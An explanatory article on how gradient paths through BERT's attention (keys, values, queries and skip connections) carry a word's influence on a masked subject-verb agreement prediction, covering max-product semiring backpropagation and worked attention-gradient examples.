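# Gradient paths through transformer attention: do keys, values or skip connections carry a token's influence?

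## How one word influences a masked prediction inside a transformer

A transformer is a neural network that represents a text as a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each word or piece of a word, and recomputes them layer by layer. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information between positions in the text. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation.

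BERT is a transformer that fills in blanks. Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google (2018, *BERT*) trained it on books and English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, replaced most of these with a mask token, and trained the network to predict the originals. A masked model like BERT uses the words on both sides of the gap, whereas a causal language model predicts each word from the words before it and can therefore write running text (Jurafsky and Martin 2026, *Masked Language Models*).

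Any other word in the sentence can affect BERT's prediction for the masked word. It is harder to tell how a given word does so, because each layer uses that word's vector in four ways at once.

### The sentence and the score

The example here comes from Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability*:

> all the other albums produced by this band [MASK] their own article

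The missing verb is "have", because an English verb in the third person present agrees with the main noun of its subject, here the plural "albums". The noun nearest to the gap is "band", so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would answer "has".

"Band" is an attractor, which Du and colleagues define as a noun that comes before the verb, is not its subject and differs from the subject in number. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), who collected the test sentences from Wikipedia, used a slightly narrower definition in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, counting only nouns between the subject and the verb. "Band" fits both definitions. "Article" is also singular, but both definitions exclude it because it comes after the verb.

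Linzen and his co-authors tested networks that read from left to right, so they cut each sentence off just before the verb. Goldberg (2019), in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, adapted the test to BERT by hiding only the verb and comparing the scores of its two forms. The full sentence gives BERT more clues. In the example, "all" before the subject and "their" after the gap both suggest a plural, so BERT could work out the answer from words other than "albums". Goldberg dropped the "is" and "are" sentences from the Wikipedia set because the words after those verbs often reveal whether the verb is singular or plural.

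The comparison comes down to one number, the agreement score:

agreement score = log p(have) − log p(has)

Here p(have) is the probability BERT assigns to "have" in the gap. A positive score means the correct form is more probable. For example, if p(have) were 0.60 and p(has) were 0.15, the score would be log(0.60/0.15) = log 4, about 1.39.

To get these probabilities, BERT uses the last layer's vector at the mask position to compute a raw score, called a logit, for each of about 30,000 tokens in its vocabulary. It then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. A token's log probability is its logit minus a term that is the same for every token. That term cancels in the subtraction above, so the agreement score is also the logit of "have" minus the logit of "has". *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses this form. The score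 depends only on these two logits, so BERT could rate "received", which also fits the gap, above both forms of "have" without changing the score.

### One layer, step by step

Du and colleagues ran their agreement experiments on one of the small BERT models that Turc, Chang and colleagues trained and released in *Well-Read Students Learn Better* (2019). This model has 6 layers, vectors of 512 numbers, and 35.4 million parameters, about a third as many as the standard BERT-base.

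BERT adds a marker token at each end of the text, so the sentence occupies 14 positions, counting one token per word. The starting vector at each position is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token, one for its place in the sequence, and one for the text segment it belongs to (BERT can take two segments at a time). Each layer then turns the 14 vectors it receives into 14 new ones. The vector at a position is called its representation. After a few layers, the representation at "albums" may contain much information about the surrounding words as well as about albums.

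A layer begins with attention, which this model splits across 8 parallel units called heads. Each head multiplies the representation at every position by three learned matrices, producing three shorter vectors of 64 numbers each: a query, a key and a value.

Take the mask position. To update it, a head compares the query from that position with the key from each of the 14 positions, including its own. The comparison is a dot product (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results), divided by the square root of the vector length so that the scores do not grow with the size of the vectors:

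s(j) = q(mask) · k(j) / √64

The head then passes the 14 scores through the softmax, a function that raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

a(j) = exp(s(j)) / [exp(s(1)) + … + exp(s(14))]

The results are the attention weights. Each lies between 0 and 1, and together they sum to 1, so one position can gain weight only if the total weight on the others falls. For example, if there were only three positions, "albums", "band" and one other, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the score of "albums" rose to 2.1 and the other two scores stayed the same, the weight on "albums" would rise to 0.69 and the weight on "band" would drop to 0.23, even though its score hadn't changed.

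Finally the head adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight:

o(mask) = a(1) v(1) + … + a(14) v(14)

In the three-position example, the mask position would receive 0.67 times the value vector from "albums", 0.24 times the one from "band", and 0.09 times the third. The head does the same for every other position, each with its own query, so it computes 14 × 14 = 196 attention weights for this sentence.

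The layer then joins the outputs of the 8 heads end to end, which gives 512 numbers again, and multiplies the result by one more learned matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that this is the same as computing each head's contribution separately and adding them up. One head can therefore move information from "albums" to the mask position while another moves different information from "band".

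The output of attention does not replace the old representation. A skip connection adds the layer's input, unchanged, to what the heads have produced. Layer normalisation then rescales the sum: it subtracts the mean of the 512 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift to each number. In the notation of Vaswani and colleagues, with x as the representation that enters:

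output = LayerNorm(x + Attention(x))

The skip connection copies x exactly, but BERT normalises after the addition, so the copy that reaches the next step has been rescaled along with everything added to it.

The layer ends with a feed-forward block, a small two-step network with its own skip connection and normalisation. This block processes each position separately, with the same weights at every position, so attention is the only part of a layer in which "albums" can affect another position.

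Queries and keys determine the attention weights, which set where a position draws information from, while values determine what information it gets. Elhage and colleagues describe these as completely separable operations. They were writing about causal models and left layer normalisation out of their equations, but a head in BERT follows the same formula, apart from the range of positions it covers. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, makes the same distinction and adds that a later layer can use its query, key or value matrix to pick up what an early layer writes into a representation.

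In the example, the key for "albums" could give it a large attention weight from the mask position while its value vector carries no information about grammatical number. Or the value could carry a clear plural signal while the key gives it a weight of 0.01, so hardly any of the signal reaches the mask position. The key and the value are separate vectors, but the head computes both from the same representation.

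### Small changes and single steps

The measure of how much "albums" matters here is the derivative. The derivative of an output with respect to an input is the change in the output per unit of change in the input, for a very small change. Du and colleagues describe it as the answer to a counterfactual question: if the input moved slightly in some direction, what is the best straight-line guess at how the output would move?

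They illustrate their method with a small function that is useful here too:

f(x, y) = eˣ + (x − y)y

At x = 0 and y = 1, the function equals 0 and its derivative with respect to y is exactly −2. Raising y to 1.01 lowers the function to −0.0201, a change of about −2 per unit of y. Raising y to 2 lowers it to −3, whereas the derivative would give an estimate of −2. The derivative is the slope at one point, so estimates based on it get worse as the step gets larger.

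For BERT, the output is the agreement score, and the inputs are the 512 numbers that represent "albums" as it enters some layer, which can change by small amounts even though the word itself cannot. Each number has its own derivative. If one had a derivative of 0.3, raising that number by 0.01 would raise the score by about 0.003. A derivative close to zero means that small changes in that number barely change the score. Replacing "albums" with "album" can change many of the 512 numbers at once and by larger amounts, so the derivatives at "albums" may not predict the effect on the score.

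A single derivative also doesn't show how the change got from the input to the output. To trace that, we can write the network as a computation graph, in which every input and arithmetic step is a node and an edge runs from each value to each step that uses it. The graph of the little function has six nodes: the inputs x and y, and four steps that raise e to the power x, subtract y from x, multiply the difference by y, and add that product to the exponential. Edges run from y to both the subtraction and the multiplication, so a small change in y reaches the output in two ways. The derivative of −2 combines both effects.

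BERT is a far larger graph of the same kind. The level of detail at which we draw it determines which questions we can use it to answer. Lu and colleagues use whole attention heads and skip connections as nodes, which is enough to tell whether influence went through a head or around it. But a key and a value inside one head fall within the same node, so their influence can't be separated in that graph. Du and colleagues divide the head into smaller nodes.

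### Where the representation of "albums" branches

The representation of "albums" can affect a layer's output by four routes, which split at the start of the layer. It goes into the skip connection and, in every head, into a key, a value and a query. At the level of single multiplications and additions, each of its 512 numbers feeds 512 key entries, 512 value entries and 512 query entries across the 8 heads, plus one addition in the skip connection.

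| Route | What a small change there alters | Positions it affects in that layer |
|---|---|---|
| Key route | How much attention weight each position gives to "albums", and so how much is left for the other words | All positions, including the mask |
| Value route | What each position receives from "albums", in proportion to that weight | All positions, including the mask |
| Query route | Where the "albums" position itself draws from | Only "albums" |
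| Skip route | The copy of the old representation that goes forward | Only "albums" |

The last column limits how influence can travel. BERT computes its answer from the final vector at the mask position alone, so any contribution from "albums" has to reach that position at some layer, and only the key and value routes connect different positions. Until then, the contribution can stay at "albums" from layer to layer through the skip route or, less directly, the query route. It can also reach the mask through other positions. For example, the position of "band" or "produced" could pick up information from "albums" in the second layer and pass it to the mask position in the fifth. Once the information reaches the mask position, it can follow any of the four routes in each remaining layer, including the route through the mask's own query.

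Du and colleagues try to identify which of these branches carries the influence of "albums" on the choice between "have" and "has", and in which layers. Small changes to "albums" could matter mainly through the key, by redirecting attention, perhaps away from "band", or mainly through the value, by changing the content that reaches the gap. To distinguish these possibilities, they examine the top gradient path, the strongest chain of derivatives from the word to the score.

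## Finding the strongest gradient path

To find the strongest gradient path, we give each path a weight, which is the product of the derivatives along its edges in the computation graph. An edge's derivative is the derivative of the operation at its end with respect to the value at its start. These derivatives are easy to calculate because each operation is simple.

We can label the four steps of the small function from the previous section, f(x, y) = eˣ + (x − y)y, as follows:

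- a = eˣ
- b = x − y
- c = b × y
- f = a + c

Two paths lead from y to f. The direct one is y → c → f. A small change in y changes c by b times as much, and c goes into the final sum unchanged, so this path's weight is b × 1 = x − y. The other path, y → b → c → f, goes through the subtraction first. Its derivatives are −1, y and 1, so its weight is −y.

The two weights add up to x − 2y, which is the ordinary derivative of f with respect to y. The same holds in any computation graph. Du and colleagues cite Bauer (1974) for the general formula:

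total gradient = sum, over all paths, of the product of the derivatives along each path

They draw the graph of this function with a derivative on each edge but don't multiply out the paths. Doing so for a few values of x, with y fixed at 1, gives:

| x | Direct path (x − y) | Path through the subtraction (−y) | Total gradient | Weight of the top gradient path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
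| 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

The first row is the case from the previous section, where the derivative of −2 is the sum of two equal contributions of −1. At x = 3, raising y from 1 to 1.01 raises f by 0.0099, which agrees with the total gradient of 1. The top gradient path alone would give a rise of 0.02. At x = 2 the two paths cancel, so the same change in y lowers f by just 0.0001, although the top path still has a weight of 1. The top path's weight is therefore the size of one contribution, and the net effect can be smaller or zero.

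### Too many paths to list

The obvious way to find the strongest path is to list every path, multiply the weights along each one and pick the path with the largest product. In *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) did this for a two-layer LSTM, a network that reads a sentence one word at a time and carries a memory forward. They kept the list short by treating each gate and each memory vector as one node, rather than making every number in it a separate node.

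When the verb came straight after the subject, there were 16 paths from the subject to the score. Putting a prepositional phrase between them, as in "boys behind the tree", increased the count to 6,946. Adding an adverb as well increased it to 41,561, about six times as many.

In every type of sentence tested, the same path made the largest positive contribution. It enters the second layer's memory at the subject and stays there until the verb. Its share of the positive total ranged from 47% in the shortest sentences with singular subjects to 3% in the longest with plural subjects, which is still a lot for one path in more than 40,000.

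They also tested whether the network depended on this path by replacing values on it with their averages. In the sentences with a prepositional phrase, this lowered accuracy from 87% to 51%, about what guessing between two verb forms would give. Doing the same to the matching path from the noun in the phrase raised accuracy to 93%. This is fairly good evidence that a strong path can identify something the network uses, at least in an LSTM.

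They didn't list paths down to the level of single numbers, though. They split only the strongest path into finer paths, and only along one stretch, which gave 650 paths. They also warned that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of words between subject and verb.

Transformers have even more paths. In their later paper on BERT, Lu and colleagues estimate that a six-layer model has at least 10⁶ if each node is a word's whole representation, and at least 10¹¹ if attention heads and skip connections are also nodes.

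Du and colleagues need a graph in which every node is a single number, which neither figure covers. Within one layer of that graph, a number at "albums" can reach any given number at the mask position through each of the 512 value entries, which gives at least 512 paths. Over six layers, with 14 × 512 = 7,168 possible nodes after each of the first five, there are at least 512⁶ × 7,168⁵ paths, or about 3 × 10³⁵. This lower bound leaves out the keys and queries. A computer that checked a billion billion paths per second would need more than ten billion years to check them all.

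Sampling paths is also a poor way to find the strongest one, since the sample may not include it. *Randomized Automatic Differentiation* (2020) uses random subsets of paths to estimate a derivative, which works because the derivative is a sum over paths and a sample can estimate a sum.

### How backpropagation avoids the list

Most of these paths share edges with one another. Suppose two paths lead from some node to the output, with weights 2 and 3, and an earlier node feeds into this one over an edge with derivative 5. The two longer paths weigh 10 and 15. We can get their sum of 25 without working out either one:

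5 × 2 + 5 × 3 = 5 × (2 + 3)

Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients when training a network, applies this to the whole graph. It works back from the output to the inputs, and at each node it stores the sum of the weights of all paths from that node to the output. It then uses that sum, rather than the separate paths, to compute the sum for the node before it.

For the small function at x = 3 and y = 1, the algorithm starts with 1 at f, then stores 1 at c and y × 1 = 1 at b. At y, it adds the contributions from c (2 × 1) and b (−1 × 1) to get the total gradient, 1.

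The saving is small here because there are only two paths. *Differentiable Programming for Computational Plasma Physics* (2024) gives the better example of a network that passes one input through three fully connected layers to one output. If the layers contain d₁, d₂ and d₃ numbers, there are d₁ × d₂ × d₃ paths. With 512 numbers in each layer, there are about 134 million paths but only 525,312 edges, and backpropagation crosses each edge once. Adding another layer of 512 would multiply the number of paths by 512 but add only 262,144 edges.

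A single backward pass through BERT therefore gives the total gradient of the agreement score for every number at every position and layer.

### From sums to maxima

This shortcut works because multiplication distributes over addition. Du and colleagues point out that other pairs of operations have the same property and backpropagation works with any of them. The general structure is a semiring, a set with two operations, ⊕ and ⊗, that satisfy four conditions.

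- ⊕ gives the same result in any order and any grouping, and some element "zero" leaves every other element unchanged under ⊕.
- ⊗ gives the same result in any grouping, and some element "one" leaves every other element unchanged under ⊗.
- ⊗ distributes over ⊕, so k ⊗ (a ⊕ b) = (k ⊗ a) ⊕ (k ⊗ b).
- Combining any element with "zero" under ⊗ gives "zero".

Ordinary addition and multiplication satisfy all four. So do the maximum and multiplication, as long as the numbers are not negative. For example, 5 × max(2, 3) and max(5 × 2, 5 × 3) both equal 15. The maximum can take the place of addition even though it cannot be undone, because the definition does not require subtraction.

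The idea is older than its use on neural networks. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) uses semirings to connect two standard algorithms for sequences. The forward-backward algorithm sums the probabilities of all possible sequences of hidden states. The Viterbi algorithm has the same structure but takes a maximum instead of a sum, which finds the single most probable sequence.

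Du and colleagues make the same switch in the path-sum formula:

weight of the top gradient path = maximum, over all paths, of the product of the derivatives along each path

The algorithm for this, max-product backpropagation, runs as follows. B(v) stands for the number it stores at node v.

1. Run the network forward and save the value at every node, because the derivatives depend on these values.
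2. Set B to the "zero" of the semiring at every node. For the maximum this is −∞, since max(−∞, w) = w for any w.
3. Set B at the output to "one", which is the number 1. The path from the output to itself has no edges, so there is nothing to multiply.
4. Go through the nodes from the output back to the inputs, in an order that reaches each node only after all the steps that use it.
5. At each node v, look at every value u that feeds into it. Multiply the derivative of v with respect to u by B(v), and if the product is larger than B(u), store it as the new B(u).

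The last step is the only one that does any calculating:

B(u) ← max(B(u), dv/du × B(v))

With a plus sign in place of the maximum, and 0 in place of −∞, this is ordinary backpropagation.

The steps so far give only the weight of the top path. To recover the path itself, the algorithm also keeps a back-pointer at each node. Whenever step 5 stores a new B(u), the algorithm records that the best path from u goes to v next. Following the pointers from an input to the output gives the whole path.

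In the small function at x = 3 and y = 1, B is 1 at f, c and b. The edge from y to c gives 2 and the edge from y to b gives −1, so the algorithm stores 2 at y with a pointer to c. The top path is y → c → f.

Each edge takes one multiplication and one comparison, so the running time is proportional to the number of edges, as in ordinary backpropagation.

"Albums" enters a layer as 512 numbers, so Du and colleagues combine the results for the separate numbers with ⊕, which adds the 512 derivatives for ordinary gradients and takes the largest of the 512 path weights for the top path. The top path is therefore a chain of single numbers that starts at one of the 512 entries and passes through, for example, one entry of one key. To compare the four routes, they find the top path through each one separately.

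### Negative derivatives

There is a mistake in this scheme as the main text of the paper presents it. Du and colleagues define their max-product semiring over all real numbers, plus infinity and minus infinity. But multiplication by a negative number does not distribute over the maximum:

- −1 × max(2, 3) = −3
- max(−1 × 2, −1 × 3) = −2

Multiplying two numbers by a negative number reverses their order. The structure they define is therefore not a semiring, and the algorithm above can return the wrong path. Suppose two paths lead from a node m to the output, with weights 2 and −3, and the edge from u to m has a derivative of −1. The two paths from u then weigh −2 and 3, so the algorithm should return 3. But it stored only the 2 at m, so it returns −2.

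The last of the four conditions also fails, because −1 × −∞ is +∞ rather than −∞. This matters at nodes with no path to the output, which keep their starting value of −∞. BERT has many of them, such as the final layer's outputs at "albums", because the score uses only the mask position. Unless the program skips these nodes, a single negative derivative further back would turn −∞ into +∞, which would exceed the value of every real path.

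These mistakes are in the definition and, going by the paper's appendix, not in the experiments. The program that Du and colleagues describe there stores two weights at each node, the most positive and the most negative, each with its own pointer. Call them high and low. To extend the paths at v back to u:

- if dv/du is zero or positive, high(u) = dv/du × high(v) and low(u) = dv/du × low(v)
- if dv/du is negative, high(u) = dv/du × low(v) and low(u) = dv/du × high(v)

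If u feeds into several steps, the program keeps the largest of the highs and the smallest of the lows. In the example, high is 2 and low is −3 at m. The edge from u to m has a derivative of −1, so high at u is −1 × −3 = 3, which is correct.

Two numbers are enough because multiplying a set of weights by a constant either keeps their order or reverses it, so the new maximum always comes from the old maximum or the old minimum. "Most negative" must mean the lowest weight, even when that weight is positive. For example, if the two paths at m weighed 2 and 3, low would be 2, and the program would need that 2 to get the right answer of −2 at u.

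These pairs form a semiring if we add an "empty" pair for nodes that cannot reach the output, although Du and colleagues do not mention this. Their general argument therefore still applies. The repair roughly doubles the work at each edge, but the running time stays proportional to the number of edges.

They also mention the simpler option of using the absolute value of every derivative. All the weights are then zero or positive, so each node needs only one number and one pointer. Maene and De Raedt (2025) avoid the problem in *The Gradient of Algebraic Model Counting* by defining the max-product semiring only on non-negative numbers.

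The signed and absolute versions can pick different paths. In the small function at x = 1.5 and y = 1, the direct path has a weight of 0.5 and the path through the subtraction has a weight of −1. The signed version picks the direct path because its weight is the most positive, while the absolute version picks the path through the subtraction because its weight is larger in magnitude. In BERT, a positive weight means that raising the number at the start of the path would raise the agreement score, and a negative weight means that it would lower the score. The paper's main definition uses the most positive path, so it could understate the strength of a route whose strongest path has a large negative weight.

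In *Analyzing Neural Network Optimization with Gradient Tracing*, DuSell had earlier described a similar method, with absolute values and back-pointers, for seeing which parts of a network matter most in training. DuSell also recognised that it amounted to backpropagation with a different semiring. As written, though, the method can miss the strongest path, because at each node it picks the edge that contributes most to the total gradient, and it calculates that contribution from totals rather than single paths. If the paths onward from a node had weights of 10 and −10, their total would be 0, and the trace would avoid the node even if the strongest path ran through it.

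### One input at a time

Max-product backpropagation finds the strongest gradient path for a single input. In both of their papers, Lu and colleagues instead wanted to find the path with the largest average weight over many inputs.

Lu and colleagues averaged derivatives because a single derivative gives the slope at only one point. In the LSTM paper, they averaged over points on a straight line from a vector halfway between the noun's singular and plural forms to the vector of the actual noun. The advantage of this method, called integrated gradients, is that the contributions add up to the full change in the score between the two ends of the line. For BERT, they used 50 points on a line from the mask token's vector to the word's vector.

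In an appendix to the BERT paper, Lu and colleagues note that an efficient exact search is possible for simple gradients but not for these averages, because the average applies to the whole product of derivatives along a path.

Suppose two paths, P and Q, lead from a node m to the output, and each path's weight is averaged over two inputs. P has weight 0 on input 1 and 10 on input 2, an average of 5. Q has weight 4 on both, an average of 4. The algorithm would therefore store P at m and discard Q. Suppose also that the edge into m from the preceding node u has a derivative of 1 on input 1 and 0 on input 2. Starting from u, P has weight 0 on both inputs, while Q has weight 4 on input 1 and 0 on input 2, an average of 2. Q is the better path from u, but the algorithm would already have discarded it.

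This cannot happen with a single input, because the edge from u multiplies both paths by the same number. With several inputs, the multiplier varies between them, so a path that is second best from m may be best from further back. The algorithm would have to keep every path that might still be best, and there can be exponentially many.

Total gradients do not have this problem because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. We can run ordinary backpropagation on each input and average the results. But if we find the top path for each input and average their weights, the result can differ from the weight of the path with the highest average. At m, the top path is Q on input 1, with weight 4, and P on input 2, with weight 10. These weights average 7, but no single path has an average above 5.

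Du and colleagues are right that their method scales where listing paths does not. It finds the exact top path at one input, whereas the greedy search that Lu and colleagues used for BERT looks for a good path over a range of inputs and may miss the best one, so the method is not an exact version of that search. The averages that Du and colleagues report over 670 sentences combine the results of separate searches, and the top path can differ from sentence to sentence.

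### Running time

A running time proportional to the number of edges can still be long. For the example sentence, applying the four attention matrices alone takes about 88 million multiplications over the six layers, and each one adds edges to the graph.

Du and colleagues report that one sentence can take several minutes on their six-layer BERT when they compute all three semirings, which give the ordinary gradient, the top path and a measure of how widely the gradient spreads over the paths. They report a total of about 10 CPU-hours for their experiments. That averages less than a minute for each of the 670 sentences, so several minutes is presumably the time for longer sentences. Lu and colleagues' greedy search took about half a minute per sentence, but it ran on a graphics processor and used a much coarser graph, so the two times are hard to compare.

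The slowness is partly due to programming. Du and colleagues wrote their own library, based on one made for teaching, and say they preferred readable code to fast code. Standard tools are also an obstacle. PyTorch, a widely used framework for neural networks, treats matrix multiplication as one operation. Its backward pass multiplies and adds in the same step, which makes it fast. Taking a maximum instead of a sum requires the separate products, which PyTorch doesn't expose. DuSell had the same problem and could time only ordinary backpropagation, as a stand-in for gradient tracing.

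*Implementing Generalized Backpropagation*, a proposal on the PyTorch developers' forum, would let users supply their own versions of both operations. Its author found no way to do this with hooks, which are functions users can attach to the backward pass. The alternative was to change PyTorch's own backpropagation code.

Later work has made semiring algorithms faster on other kinds of graph. Maene and De Raedt, who cite Du and colleagues, apply semiring backpropagation to logical formulas written as circuits of sums and products. Their version needs memory proportional to the number of nodes, while a straightforward version needs memory proportional to the number of edges, which can be far more numerous. They report that their program runs several orders of magnitude faster than PyTorch and JAX, another common framework. But their circuits have no softmax or layer normalisation, so the program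 would not run on BERT without changes.

*Fast and General Automatic Differentiation for Finite-State Methods* (2026) computes gradients over several semirings, including one based on the maximum, for finite-state automata (machines that move between a fixed set of states as they read a sequence). *Streaming Structured Inference with Flash-SemiCRF* (2026) runs semiring algorithms on graphics processors for models that divide a long sequence into labelled segments. It calculates each edge's weight when needed instead of storing them all, so its memory use does not grow with the length of the sequence, and it can handle whole genomes. Calculating weights this way might also help with BERT, where storing the edges is a large part of the burden, but neither paper tries it on a transformer's gradients.

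## What the equations of attention say about each route

For attention, we can write the total gradient through each route as a short formula, without any search. We can see from the formulas what makes each route's gradient large or small, which limits what we can conclude from a large gradient.

### The four formulas

As before, the output o of one head in BERT's last layer, at the mask position, is the sum over positions j of the value vectors v(j), weighted by the attention weights a(j). Let g be the derivative of the agreement score with respect to o, which has 64 entries, as o does. It accounts for every step after the head: the output matrix, the normalisation, the feed-forward block and the prediction. The dot product g · v(j) is the rate at which the agreement score rises as we add a little of v(j) to o. It is positive for a value vector that favours "have" and negative for one that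 favours "has".

The value route takes one step. A small change in v(j) moves o by a(j) times as much, so the derivative is:

value route: a(j) × g

The key route takes three steps:

1. The key changes the attention score s(j) = q · k(j)/√64, where q is the mask's query. The derivative of s(j) with respect to the key is q/√64.
2. The attention score changes all the weights. Raising s(j) raises a(j) at the rate a(j) × (1 − a(j)) and lowers each other weight a(i) at the rate a(j) × a(i).
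3. The weights change the output. Adding up the effects of step 2, o moves at the rate a(j) × (v(j) − o), which is towards v(j) and away from the current mixture.

Multiplying these together and taking the dot product with g gives:

key route: a(j) × [g · (v(j) − o)] × q/√64

The mask's query takes part in all 14 attention scores, so its derivative is a sum with one term for each position:

query route: the sum over j of a(j) × [g · (v(j) − o)] × k(j)/√64

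This is the formula for the query at the mask position. The formula for the query at "albums" has the same form but uses the attention weights, output and g at that position.

Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) prove all three formulas in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) also derive them in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, but with opposite signs, because they use a training loss, where lower is better, rather than the agreement score, where higher is better.

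The skip route is the simplest. Addition has a derivative of 1, so whatever gradient arrives at the sum of the old representation and the attention output passes to the old representation unchanged:

skip route: u

Here u is the derivative of the agreement score with respect to the sum at that same position. BERT normalises after the addition, so the skip connection and the heads go through the same normalisation at each position. Chen and colleagues study newer models that normalise before attention. In those models only the attention branch goes through the normalisation, which weakens the branch's gradient more when the representation is large. A comparison of skip and attention gradients in one design may therefore not hold in the other.

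To compare all four routes, we also have to carry the key, value and query gradients back through their matrices to the 512 numbers of the representation. This removes an arbitrary difference of scale. Doubling the key matrix and halving the query matrix leaves every attention weight the same but halves the gradient at the key vector. Multiplying that gradient by the doubled key matrix restores it, so the gradient at the representation doesn't change. Du and colleagues compare the routes at the representation, where the routes split.

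The value and key formulas both contain the attention weight a(j), which explains part of a result in Lu and colleagues' work on BERT. In their agreement tests, the attention head on the strongest pattern was also the head with the largest attention weight 57% to 59% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance with eight heads. They note that the match should be only partial, because the attention weights depend on the input and so contribute to the gradient.

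### Steering attention and supplying content

The value and key formulas correspond to the two roles described earlier, supplying content and steering attention. Agarwal and colleagues call these content and routing. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms content and control, and its key and query terms contain the same product of a(j) and g · (v(j) − o).

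*Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) combines the two parts in one equation, for a form of attention that mixes the outputs of earlier layers instead of words. The equation is also useful for understanding BERT, because it shows how much less a key can affect the output than a value can. A change in the value can move the output in any of 64 directions, while a change in the key acts only through a single number, the attention score, and so can only move the output towards v(j) or away from it. If the change in the key is at right angles to the query, it has no effect on that reading.

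The important term in the key formula is v(j) − o, which compares the value at position j with the average value the head is already getting. In reinforcement learning, this kind of comparison is called an action's "advantage", meaning how much better the action does than the average action under the current policy. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) proves that the gradient of an attention score has the form of an advantage-based update. The attention weights correspond to the policy, and g · v(j) corresponds to the reward for attending to position j.

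So a large positive key gradient at "albums" means that attending more to "albums" would raise the agreement score, because of what its value contains. The key itself need not contain the information that "albums" is plural.

### An example with two nouns

We can check this with a made-up head small enough to work out by hand. Suppose the mask position can attend only to "albums" and "band", and every query, key and value is a single number. Each noun's representation has two entries:

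- role, which is higher for a noun that looks more like the subject of the missing verb
- number, which is +1 for a plural noun and −1 for a singular one

The key copies the role entry and the value copies the number entry, each with a weight of 1. Here g = 1 and q = 2, and dividing the attention scores by √1 leaves them unchanged.

If the role of "albums" is 0.42 higher than that of "band", the attention weights are 0.7 and 0.3. The output is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4, and the gradients at "albums" are:

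- value route: 0.7 × 1 = 0.7
- key route: 0.7 × (1 − 0.4) × 2 = 0.84

The key route is stronger, although the key contains no information about grammatical number. If we replaced "albums" with "album" and kept its role the same, the output would fall from 0.4 to −1, and all of this change would go through the value.

The opposite can also happen. Suppose we replace "band" with a plural noun in the same role. The key of "albums" and both attention weights stay the same, but both values are now +1, so the output is 1 and v(j) − o is 0. The key gradient at "albums" drops from 0.84 to 0, while its value gradient is still 0.7. The key gradient at a word therefore depends on the values of the other words, and here it would be zero even if the keys perfectly encoded each noun's number.

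To find out whether grammatical number travels through the key, we need to know what happens to the key when the number changes. Write Δk and Δv for the changes in the key and value at "albums" when we make it slightly less plural. The effects on the agreement score are then approximately:

- through the key: a(j) × [g · (v(j) − o)] × (q · Δk)/√64
- through the value: a(j) × (g · Δv)

In the example, Δk is zero, so the key carries no information about number, however large the key gradient is. The path weights that Du and colleagues compare don't include Δk or Δv, so they measure how sensitive the score is to a route, not what information the route carries. The back-pointers identify the entry where the top path starts, but the entries of a real BERT representation have no labels like "role" and "number".

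Du and colleagues only speculate that strong key gradients reflect the need to weight the subject and the attractors properly, which is a claim about how keys direct attention. The formula is consistent with that claim, but it would not support the stronger claim that BERT stores the subject's number in its key.

### Why concentrated attention weakens the key gradient

The balance between the two routes in the example depends on how much attention "albums" already gets. We can vary this by changing the difference in role and leaving everything else alone:

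| Weight on "albums" | Output | Value route at "albums" | Key route at "albums" | Key route at "band" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.84 | −0.84 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.36 | −0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 | −0.04 |

When the attention weight on "albums" is 0.99, the output o is almost the same as the value v(j) of "albums". Because v(j) − o is close to zero, attending even more to "albums" hardly changes the output, and the key gradient almost disappears. The value gradient is close to its maximum, because nearly all of any change in the value reaches the output.

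Attention is saturated when the weight a(j) is so close to 0 or 1 that small changes in keys or queries barely move it. A weight near 0 weakens both the key and value routes, while a weight near 1 leaves only the value route. In a causal language model, the first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is always exactly 1 and its output always equals its own value. Chen and colleagues prove that the gradient at its query is exactly zero.

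A key can therefore have a large effect even when its gradient is small. Suppose the weight on "albums" is 0.99, and we lower its role by about 2.3, until it matches that of "band". The weight falls to 0.5 and the output falls from 0.98 to 0. Multiplying the reduction by the derivative, 0.04, gives a predicted fall of about 0.09, less than a tenth of the actual fall. In this head the key keeps attention on the right noun, and its gradient is nearly zero because the weight on that noun is already close to 1.

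In the example, the key route is stronger when the weight on "albums" is below 0.75, and the value route is stronger above that. This threshold is specific to the example. If q were 4, it would be 0.875, because a larger query makes the attention score respond more to the key. The comparison between key and value gradients partly reflects how concentrated the head's attention already is.

Agarwal and colleagues use the same formula to explain how attention develops during training. Gradient descent raises the attention scores of tokens whose values help the prediction more than average, then adjusts those values to suit the positions that attend to them. They argue that attention often settles early while the values continue to improve. On that account, a large key gradient in a trained model means that shifting attention in this sentence could still improve the prediction.

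### A gain for one word is a loss for the others

The last two columns of the table add up to zero for any number of words. The gradient of the agreement score with respect to the attention score s(j) is a(j) × [g · (v(j) − o)]. Adding this up over all positions gives g · (o − o) = 0, because the weighted values sum to o and the weights sum to 1.

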